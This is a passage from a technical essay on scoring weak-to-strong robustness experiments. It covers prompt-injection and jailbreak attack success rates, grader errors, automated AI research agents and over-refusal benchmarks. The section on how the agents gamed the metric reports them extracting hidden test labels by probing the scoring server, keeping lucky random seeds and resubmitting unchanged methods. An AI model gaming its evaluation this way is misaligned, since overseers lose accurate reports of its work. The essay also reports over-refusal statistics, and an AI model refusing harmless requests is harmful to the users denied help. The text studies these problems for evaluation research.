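A single number with a clear meaning is the median number of attempts to failure, the budget at which the attacker has broken half of the requests. In the example with per-attempt probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the medians are 35, 69 and 139 attempts. They don't depend on the attack budget, provided it is large enough. But PGR calculated from the medians is:

(69 − 35) / (139 − 35) = 0.33

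The repaired score for the same models is 0.67. Both scores are correct, because halving the failure rate doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs. Compared with the weak supervisor, the student removes two-thirds of the avoidable failures per attempt but adds only a third of the extra attempts that the ceiling would require. Someone worried about the number of successful attacks would prefer the score based on failures, and someone who wants to wear attackers out would prefer the one based on attempts.

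The median can also be calculated only if the model fails on at least half of the requests. After 200 attempts in the coding test, Opus 5 had failed in 13 of 40 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in seven, so we know only that their medians are above 200 attempts. We therefore can't calculate PGR, even though two of the three models are doing well.

The median number of attempts, taken over successful attacks only, doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. By this measure, a model that failed on a single request at the first attempt would look worse than one that failed on every request at the tenth. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a median of 19 rounds of optimization for successful attacks on its own defence and 11 for an earlier one. The average attack success rates (ASRs) were 2.9% and 12.5%, so each median describes only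 the small minority of cases in which the defence failed.

*Fair ASR* instead uses the average number of attempts, counting an unbroken request as having used the whole budget. This average always exists, but it again depends on the budget. In the invented example, PGR computed from this average is 0.56 with a budget of 100 attempts and 0.34 with a budget of 1,000.

For most studies, I would report the three ASRs at a small, a medium and a large budget, and PGR only where the gap is clearly larger than its error. A failure rate per attempt is a reasonable summary if the repaired score stays level across budgets, but readers need the curve if the score drifts.

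### One attack for all three models, or one for each

PGR requires the same attack budget for all three models, but some published comparisons of attacks have used unequal budgets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe one in which a method with an ASR of 89% had 392 attempts at each request, while a method with an ASR of 31% had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. They compare the unequal budgets to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and after three in the other.

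Evaluators also have to decide whether to use the same attack on every model. Suppose an attacker tunes an attack on the ceiling and reuses it on the other two models. The attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the ceiling, but only 40% against the weak supervisor and 35% against the student, because those two models don't fully share the weaknesses it exploits. If the attacker tuned a separate attack on each model, the ASRs might be 90% for the weak supervisor, 75% for the student and 60% for the ceiling.

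PGR with the reused attack = (35 − 40) / (60 − 40) = −0.25

PGR with separate attacks = (75 − 90) / (60 − 90) = 0.50

The ceiling is the most robust of the three models, but it looks the least robust when the attack was developed only against it. Reusing that attack on the other two measures transfer, or how well an attack built for one model works on another, while developing a separate attack for each model comes closer to measuring worst-case resistance.

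If PGR is meant to show how robust the student is against a determined opponent, each of the three models needs its own attacks. The attacker should also get the same amount of tuning on each model, not just the same number of final attempts. Measuring transfer is legitimate too, since real attackers often reuse what has worked elsewhere, but then the attack should come from a fourth model so that none of the three is at a special disadvantage.

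The choice of attack budget can greatly change the score. *SecOPD* (2026) tested an undefended model, an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign and its own new defence. These can stand in for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling, respectively, again only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecOPD | PGR of Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.4% | 28.9% | 1.3% | 0.72 |
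| Trained separately on each model | 97.9% | 94.0% | 9.0% | 0.04 |

Against fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign closes most of the gap between no defence and the best defence, but it closes almost none of the gap against an attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign. This reference gap is about 90 points or more in both rows, so small denominators don't explain the difference.

In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker trained directly against the test cases, but in its coding test, the attacker trained on a set of earlier models and then attacked the newest ones. If those earlier models included Opus 4.8, the attack was tuned partly on the model I used as the weak supervisor. That would widen the reference gap and raise the PGR for Opus 5.

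The measured ASR is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. When each model is attacked separately, the search may happen to go well on one and badly on another, so a student that seems more robust than its ceiling may simply have faced a less successful search. Repeating the search several times on each model and using the strongest result would reduce this problem, but it multiplies the compute needed.

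Attack success rates should also count only the injections that the model encountered. Anthropic did this in its browser test for Opus 4.5 because models of different ability may visit different pages. Otherwise, a small supervisor that never opened a page containing an injection would get credit for resisting it.

### When the grader is wrong

In large tests, the grader is usually another AI model. Its errors change the measured ASR in a simple way, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain:

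measured ASR = (share of harmful answers flagged) × true ASR + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true ASR)

If the two shares are the same for all three models, this is a linear rescaling of the true ASR, so PGR doesn't change. If they differ between models, PGR is biased. In the example below, the grader flags every harmful answer and, in some cases, also 10% of harmless ones.

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
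|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 10% for all three models | 64% | 55% | 46% | 0.50 |
| 10% for the student only | 60% | 55% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 10% for the ceiling only | 60% | 50% | 46% | 0.71 |

A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still misstate the difference between their attack success rates (ASRs). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. The measured ASR is 46% for one model, because the grader tends to miss its harmful answers, and 60% for the other, because the grader tends to flag its harmless ones.

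Repeated attempts magnify these errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts, even if every answer was harmless. If the rate is the same for all three models, PGR is still correct, because the false alarms shrink each model's survival rate by the same factor. With a 1% rate in the earlier example, PGR after 100 attempts stays at 0.49, but the reference gap narrows from 47 points to 17. If the grader instead wrongly flags 0.5% of the student's answers and none of the other models', PGR falls to 0.19.

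A grader that misses half of the harmful answers from every model has nearly the same effect as halving the attack budget, so PGR after 100 attempts would be 0.58 instead of 0.49. Equal error rates therefore guarantee an unbiased PGR only when they apply to the final verdict on each request, and it is not enough for evaluators to find equal miss rates on single answers.

There is good evidence that graders' error rates vary by model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one of the researchers labelled 1,040 of them by hand. The hand labels gave similar ASRs, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 5 of 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but 16 of 26 from Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look safer (1.9% against 4.4%).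 OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look less safe (7.7% against 3.5%), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

If Llama 2 were the weak supervisor and Llama 3 the student, the student's ASR would be 2.5 points better with one grader and 4.2 points worse with the other. These differences are larger than some of the reference gaps discussed earlier. One person made the hand labels, which involved some judgement, particularly about fake news, but the disagreement between the two graders doesn't depend on those labels. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found similar model-specific differences between the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, another common grader, across 25 models.

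StrongREJECT dates from 2024. It was an advance on simply searching answers for phrases of refusal, because it also asks how specific and convincing an answer is. Attacks turned out to be harder to grade than the examples that researchers had used to check such tools. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the alarms were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also states that the lowest harm rating was the most common.)

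On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. This probably understates their accuracy, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the selection, which left out the easy refusals. The result is still a concern for tests with many attempts, where a single false alarm is enough to count a request as broken.

Anthropic used an AI grader in its browser test for Opus 4.5 and called the resulting estimate of robustness conservative, because the grader sometimes raised false alarms but missed almost nothing. That is sensible for a safety report on one model, but in PGR, false alarms on the weak supervisor's answers make the student look better. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the grader with a program that checks whether the injected action took place. Where such a check isn't possible, evaluators should have people label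 a sample of answers from each of the three models, including answers that the grader passed as harmless, and compare the error rates before calculating PGR.

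## Automated researchers in 2026: scoring against perfect performance instead of a ceiling

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research on their own, with a score to maximize. The April study used PGR as the score, while the August study used the share of headroom closed, which is the fraction of the gap between the baseline and perfect performance that a method closes. This score doesn't need a ceiling model, so it still works when the ceiling is no harder to attack than the weak supervisor.

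### Nine agents with PGR as their target

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find better weak-to-strong training methods. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. The agents shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server, which held the true test labels and returned a PGR.

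Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they still scored almost triple the human result.

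A PGR of 0.97 means that the student nearly matched its ceiling, but the ceiling may make many mistakes. The study reports its main results as PGRs, without the accuracies behind them. If the supervisor had scored 60% and the ceiling 75%, for example, the student would have scored about 74.6% and still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Wen and colleagues avoided tiny denominators by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them. That is sensible for research on training methods, but someone measuring attack resistance may not be able to find such a pair.

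The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

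A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models but improved Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full study describes another with a PGR of 0.93. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4's preferences poorly, because they asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first. The trial shows that a high PGR on one pair of models is weak evidence about another, though a single trial can't show that the agents' methods fail on large models.

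### How the agents gamed PGR

Some agents found ways to raise PGR without using the weak supervisor. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On coding, where the task was to judge whether programs worked, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. PGR compares three accuracies, so gains from these tricks count in full even though the weak labels contributed nothing to them.

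Agents also exploited the server. In an extreme case, one trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Others extracted true labels by changing one prediction, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether PGR went up. This works because the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are fixed, so each additional correct answer always raises PGR by the same amount:

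increase in PGR = 1 / (number of test questions × reference gap)

With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, each additional correct answer raises PGR by 0.005. With a gap of one point, it raises PGR by 0.1, so five stolen labels could raise PGR by as much as 0.5. A small reference gap therefore increases the gain from cheating and makes honest scores noisier.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Even the legitimate methods benefited from repeated feedback on the test set, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence, because the agents hadn't developed the methods on those tasks.

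### Ten alignment failures, scored against perfection

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on open models with two to seven billion parameters. There was no weak supervisor. The agents were far more capable than the models they were fixing, but they weren't allowed to train those models on their own answers or on those of any larger model. Each benchmark was scored as follows:

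share of headroom closed = (score after training − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it, and a perfect score is 1. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score.

The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, so an agent can't score well if it neglects the hardest benchmark. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. Like clipping PGR, setting the score to zero hides how large a loss was.

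| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
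| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken beliefs | 26% |

The ten failures include jailbreaks and prompt injection but not over-refusal, although in several experiments the researchers rejected methods that increased over-refusal. The jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests with a role-play persona, a rewording, or an adversarial suffix (text added to the end of a request to defeat safety training). These attacks appear to be ready-made rather than adapted to each newly trained model, so the 67% probably overstates resistance to a persistent attacker.

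Most of these figures are also the best of 150 or more attempts, which makes them somewhat optimistic. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, while proposals from experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three further ways. The top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The third test was Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and questions the target model over one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better on almost every failure and almost every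 conversation length.

The improvement was sometimes quite different in the audit than on the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations, the deception rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7. The best possible rating is 1, so this closes 1.8 / 6.5, or 28%, of the headroom, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86% of the headroom, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. The share of headroom closed depends on the test, so 82% on the benchmarks doesn't mean that four-fifths of a model's dishonesty has gone.

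### What the score doesn't charge for

The researchers rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. They didn't subtract lost capability from the safety score. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the jailbreak and prompt-injection methods. Passing the check rules out a collapse in capability, but it doesn't show that a model is as useful as before.

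Making the model refuse more requests is an even easier way to close headroom. In a separate jailbreak experiment, three teams of agents each optimized for a single benchmark, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the headroom and the accepted ones 29%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. Compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%, well below the required minimum of 58%. The teams' winning methods barely changed average scores on the three refusal benchmarks that each team hadn't optimized for.

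The same thing happened when agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With ten harms, one that doesn't improve would reduce a plain geometric mean to zero, so Chen and colleagues changed the formula:

score = (number of harms reduced / 10) × geometric mean of the shares closed on those harms

The best accepted method closed 21.6% of the headroom. The highest-scoring method closed 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Choosing by this score alone would therefore have selected the wrong model. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

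The agents cheated outright less often than might be expected from these incentives. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts at the ten separate failures. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a winning method. The monitor might have missed more careful cheating, but the agents usually revealed their intentions in their written reasoning.

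### Relative risk reduction and its link to PGR

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the natural baseline is the weak supervisor. Writing W for its ASR, S for the student's and C for the ceiling's, and remembering that a perfect ASR is zero:

student's share of headroom closed = (S − W) / (0 − W) = 1 − S / W

Medical researchers call this quantity the relative risk reduction and usually use it to express vaccine efficacy. An efficacy of 90% means that vaccinated people fell ill at a tenth of the rate of unvaccinated people. If an attacker succeeds on 60% of requests against the weak supervisor and 45% against the student, the student closes 25% of the headroom. The formula doesn't involve the ceiling. It is undefined only when the weak supervisor is already perfect, and it is negative whenever the student is easier to attack than its supervisor.

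PGR is the ratio of two such shares. Let P be the perfect score on any scale, and divide the top and bottom of PGR by P − W:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W) = [(S − W) / (P − W)] / [(C − W) / (P − W)]

The numerator is now the share of headroom the student closes, and the denominator is the share the ceiling closes. Because PGR depends only on their ratio, different pairs of shares can give the same PGR. A PGR of 0.5 could come from shares of 40% and 80%, or from 1% and 2%.

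In the invented example at the start, the ASRs are 92% for the weak supervisor, 90% for the student and 91% for the ceiling. The student closes 2.2% of the headroom and the ceiling closes 1.1%, so the PGR is 200%. If the ceiling's ASR were one point higher, the PGR would be undefined, and if it were two points higher, the PGR would be −200%. The student's share of the headroom would still be 2.2%. With 100 requests per model and independent results, the usual 95% interval for a relative risk puts that share between about −7% and 10%. The interval is finite and includes zero, so the student may not have improved at all.

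The Qwen reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, with their one-pair gap, show the same contrast in real data. The accuracies come from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of headroom closed | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 87.97% | 0% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 88.05% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Naive student | 88.79% | 7% | 1,025% |
| Confidence-based student | 89.20% | 10% | 1,538% |
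| ANCHOR student | 90.18% | 18% | 2,763% |
| SEAM student | 91.33% | 28% | 4,200% |

The weak supervisor misjudged 147 of the 1,222 test pairs, and the SEAM student misjudged 41 fewer, a 27.9% reduction. If the supervisor had judged one more pair correctly, PGR would have been undefined, but SEAM's reduction would only have fallen to 27.4%. The ceiling made only 0.7% fewer errors than the supervisor, which shows that the PGRs were huge because training on true labels had barely helped.

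Shares of headroom are also easier to compare between models. The Llama student trained with SEAM on the same data closed 56% of its headroom, twice the Qwen student's share, although its PGR was only 236%. Shares also keep the correct sign when the gap reverses. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen students trained on HelpSteer3 closed 20% of the headroom with SEAM and −6% with ANCHOR, while their PGRs were −796% and +253%, respectively.

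The link to PGR also holds for geometric means, because the ratio of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the ratios. This helps interpret the last experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. With the released model as the ceiling, the equivalent of PGR is 65 / 72, or 0.90. If both models improved on all ten kinds of harm, this is the geometric mean of ten separate PGRs. The released model is itself well short of a perfect score, so 0.90 does not mean that the safety gap is nearly closed.

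### When perfection is the wrong reference

The student's share of the headroom can't alone show how much harm the weak labels did. In the earlier example, the ASR was 70% for the weak supervisor, 50% for the student, 60% for a plain ceiling and 20% for an adversarially trained one. The student closes 29% of the headroom and leaves 71%, whichever ceiling the researchers prefer. Training on true labels would have left 86% with the plain recipe and 29% with adversarial training. Researchers still need a ceiling to judge that harm, but they can report the ceiling's share next to the student's instead of dividing by it.

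A perfect score may also be out of reach because some of the test labels are wrong or debatable. This matters a lot on Anthropic Helpful, where even the large Qwen model trained on the dataset's own labels scored 71.31%. SEAM's gain of 8.20 points closes 20% of the distance from its supervisor to 100%, but 69% of the distance to this model. Scoring against 100% therefore makes a large gain look modest. It doesn't change the ranking of students with the same supervisor, which is the same whether the ceiling is 100% or 71.31%.

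For ASR, zero is a meaningful target, but a grader that wrongly flags harmless answers can make it unreachable. In the earlier example, a grader that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers from every model raised the weak supervisor's ASR from 60% to 64% and the student's from 50% to 55%. The student's share of headroom closed fell from 17% to 14%, but PGR didn't change, which is an advantage of PGR when the reference gap is wide. If the grader instead misses the same fraction of each model's harmful answers, neither measure changes.

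The denominator is also small when the baseline is nearly perfect. If an attacker succeeds on 1% of requests against the weak supervisor and 3% against the student, the student's share is −200%, even though with 100 requests the difference is only two successful attacks. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. The weak supervisor usually does badly under strong attacks, so a nearly perfect baseline should be less common than a near-zero reference gap.

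The share also doesn't show how common the remaining failures are. Cutting ASR from 90% to 45% closes half of the headroom, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. Medical researchers report the absolute risk reduction alongside the relative one for this reason, and safety researchers can likewise report the raw gain alongside the share. The share also depends on the attack budget. In the earlier example with success rates of 2%, 1% and 0.5% per attempt, the student closes 50% of the headroom after one attempt, 27% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. After 1,000 attempts the ceiling has closed only 0.7%, so reporting the student's and ceiling's shares together at least makes it clear that every model has failed.

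Weather forecasters have long used the same formula. A forecast's skill score is its improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The reference might be the average weather for the date, or a prediction that tomorrow will be like today. A forecaster looks more skilful when the reference is easy to beat, just as a student looks better when its weak supervisor performs poorly. The problem of a moving baseline also remains when perfect performance replaces the ceiling. When voting improved both the supervisors and the student in the Tulsa safety pilot, the student's share of headroom fell from 9.1% to 8.6%, and its PGR also fell.

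A forecaster's reference is something that anyone could use instead of the forecast. The weak supervisor isn't always the best alternative to the student, because developers could take the true labels that trained the supervisor and train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* makes this comparison with an outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the directly trained strong model / error of the student

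Here the directly trained model sees only the supervisor's small labelled dataset, whereas the ceiling also has true labels for the student's examples. A ratio above 1 means that weak supervision worked better than training directly on the small dataset. The share of headroom the student closes, with the directly trained model as the baseline, is 1 − 1 / (outperforming ratio).

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If the ASR is 70% for the weak supervisor, 50% for the student and 40% for the directly trained model, the student closes 29% of the gap between its supervisor and perfect performance. Measured from the directly trained model instead, that share is −25%, and the outperforming ratio is 0.8. In the simulations in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the student also beat its supervisor but lost to the directly trained model when the strong and weak models relied on largely the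 same features of the data. When the features overlapped little, the student beat both until the labelled dataset was large enough for direct training to win.

This check is useful in experiments and takes one more training run. It may not be available when the supervisors are people, because human judgement doesn't come from a labelled dataset that developers could give to the strong model instead.

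## Benign look-alike prompts: measuring refusals that should not happen

In the August 2026 study, the highest-scoring method for GLM-4-32B made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and the researchers noticed only because they had tested for it. Similarly, a student in a weak-to-strong experiment could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Evaluators guard against this with benign look-alike prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some current models refuse almost none of these prompts in plain text. But a model that passes this test can still refuse nearly every harmless request disguised the way an attacker would disguise a harmful one, and attack tests rarely check for this.

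### How a student could learn to refuse by keyword

Suppose a weak supervisor labels prompts as safe or unsafe and calls every prompt containing the word "kill" unsafe. It will be right about murder and wrong about weeds and frozen programs. A strong student can often see past random labelling errors, because they follow no pattern. These errors follow a very simple one, so the student can easily learn it, and a test made up only of harmful prompts will reward the student for doing so. Here is an invented case:

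| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 40% | 10% | 20% | 150% |
| Over-refusal rate | 30% | 60% | 5% | −120% |

Judged by ASR alone, the student beats its ceiling, but it also refuses twice as many look-alike prompts as its supervisor.

True labels prevent this only if the training data include look-alikes. The safe prompts in the Tulsa pilot didn't resemble harmful ones, so a model could probably have sorted most of that data by keyword. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, suspect that Meta's Llama 2 had this problem, with words like "killing" appearing mostly in unsafe contexts during its safety training. They couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

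### XSTest: 250 questions written by hand

XSTest has 25 harmless questions for each of ten ways a prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Each question is a single English sentence. Some use words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke) or figures of speech (killing time at an airport). Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, historical atrocities, or the private details of fictional characters.

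Röttger and colleagues then made the smallest edits that would turn these questions into harmful ones, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person" in a question about killing. There are only 200 harmful questions because each one about discrimination or privacy corresponds to two harmless ones. The pairing is useful because a model that relies on the word "kill" will treat the questions about the process and the person alike.

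Two researchers read each answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. The 2023 results are dated, but they clearly show the problem of models refusing benign prompts. A system prompt is the instruction that a developer puts before every conversation.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal | Harmful: partial refusal |
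|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt looks best on the harmful questions, but it fully refused 24 of the 25 harmless questions about games, films and similar settings. The prompt added very little protection, since Llama 2 without it still didn't fully comply with any harmful question. Without the prompt, it also fully refused far fewer harmless questions. Meta dropped the prompt after criticism that included an early version of this study.

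### OR-Bench: 80,000 prompts written by a model

Writing questions by hand is slow, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After removing duplicates, they had Mixtral rewrite each request as five prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

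GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each prompt was safe. If a prompt failed the vote, a model without safety moderation answered it, and OR-Bench still included the prompt if the panel judged the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. OR-Bench also has 600 harmful prompts, but these aren't minimal edits of the harmless ones, so it lacks XSTest's close pairing.

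For a quicker and harder test, Cui and colleagues selected about 1,000 of the harmless prompts that several leading models had refused. They tested 32 models on these and on the harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cut their refusals of the hard harmless prompts from 57% to 13%, but the last version rejected only 62% of the harmful prompts.

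A correlation across models doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. GPT-4 Turbo refused 12.7% of hard prompts, the same rate as that last GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was much safer. Adding a safety system prompt also affected models very differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large rejected about 20% and 10% more.

The hard set also exaggerates refusal, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose prompts that models had already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard one. An early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49% and 57%, so the difference between the two models grew from 24 points to about 42. A PGR for over-refusal would therefore depend on which set the evaluators used.

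### How current models score

Anthropic reports both kinds of error in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The tests cover single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless requests involve sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. The card gives figures for the model through the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai, the consumer product, with one.

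| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

Within each model, greater safety still comes with more over-refusal, but the increase is now much smaller. The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47% and added only 0.34 percentage points of over-refusal. The trade-off is hard to see between models. The rank correlation, which was 0.89 in OR-Bench, is 0.2 for the five models on the API and zero for the four on claude.ai, though results from a handful of models from one company aren't conclusive.

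Rates this low again cause the problem of tiny denominators, this time because every model succeeds. If Fable 5 were the weak supervisor and Fable 5.1 the ceiling, the reference gap on the API would be 0.01 points.

Users may also see more refusals than the table suggests, because Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 block less defensive coding work than those for Fable 5, but more than those for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 itself refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic, but it also refuses more legitimate ones.

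Researchers outside Anthropic have found similarly low rates on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from public over-refusal benchmarks and describes the classic benchmarks as close to saturated. Some models that take audio input refuse far more often. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests such models, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Average refusals fell when the models also got a written description of the background, so part of the problem was poor use of the context in the recording.

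XSTest remains useful for finding the side effects of defences. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. With two of the defences, models refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, so those tasks alone would have shown almost no side effect. But the same two defences raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points.

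### Disputed labels, partial answers and familiar prompts

People can disagree about whether a look-alike prompt is harmless. Cui and colleagues cite an OpenAI example in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The assistant is expected to answer, although the same answer would help a shoplifter. Their panel of models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of safe ones. At these error rates, if one candidate prompt in ten is harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass will be harmful.

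That is only about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, but it is more than the whole hard set. Selecting prompts that models refuse will tend to concentrate these errors. Suppose 20% of the mislabelled prompts and 1% of the truly harmless ones draw enough refusals to be selected. The hard set would then contain about 290 harmful prompts and 790 harmless ones, and a model that refused only the harmful prompts would have an over-refusal rate of 27%. The two selection rates are invented, but the example shows why evaluators should recheck the labels after choosing the hard prompts.

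Papers also differ in how they score partial answers. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities, then listed ways to pass the time. XSTest counts this as a partial refusal. The grading instructions in *DoubtProbe* (2026) count any materially useful reply as an answer, however cautious. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale on which declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative is only a soft refusal, whereas XSTest counts a reply that offers nothing but alternatives as a full refusal.

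The choice of grading method affects PGR. Röttger and colleagues graded the same answers by hand, by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and with GPT-4. To illustrate the arithmetic only, the table treats Llama 2 with its system prompt as the weak supervisor, Llama 2 without it as the student, and GPT-4 as the ceiling.

| What counts as a refusal | "Weak supervisor" | "Student" | "Ceiling" | PGR |
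|---|---|---|---|---|
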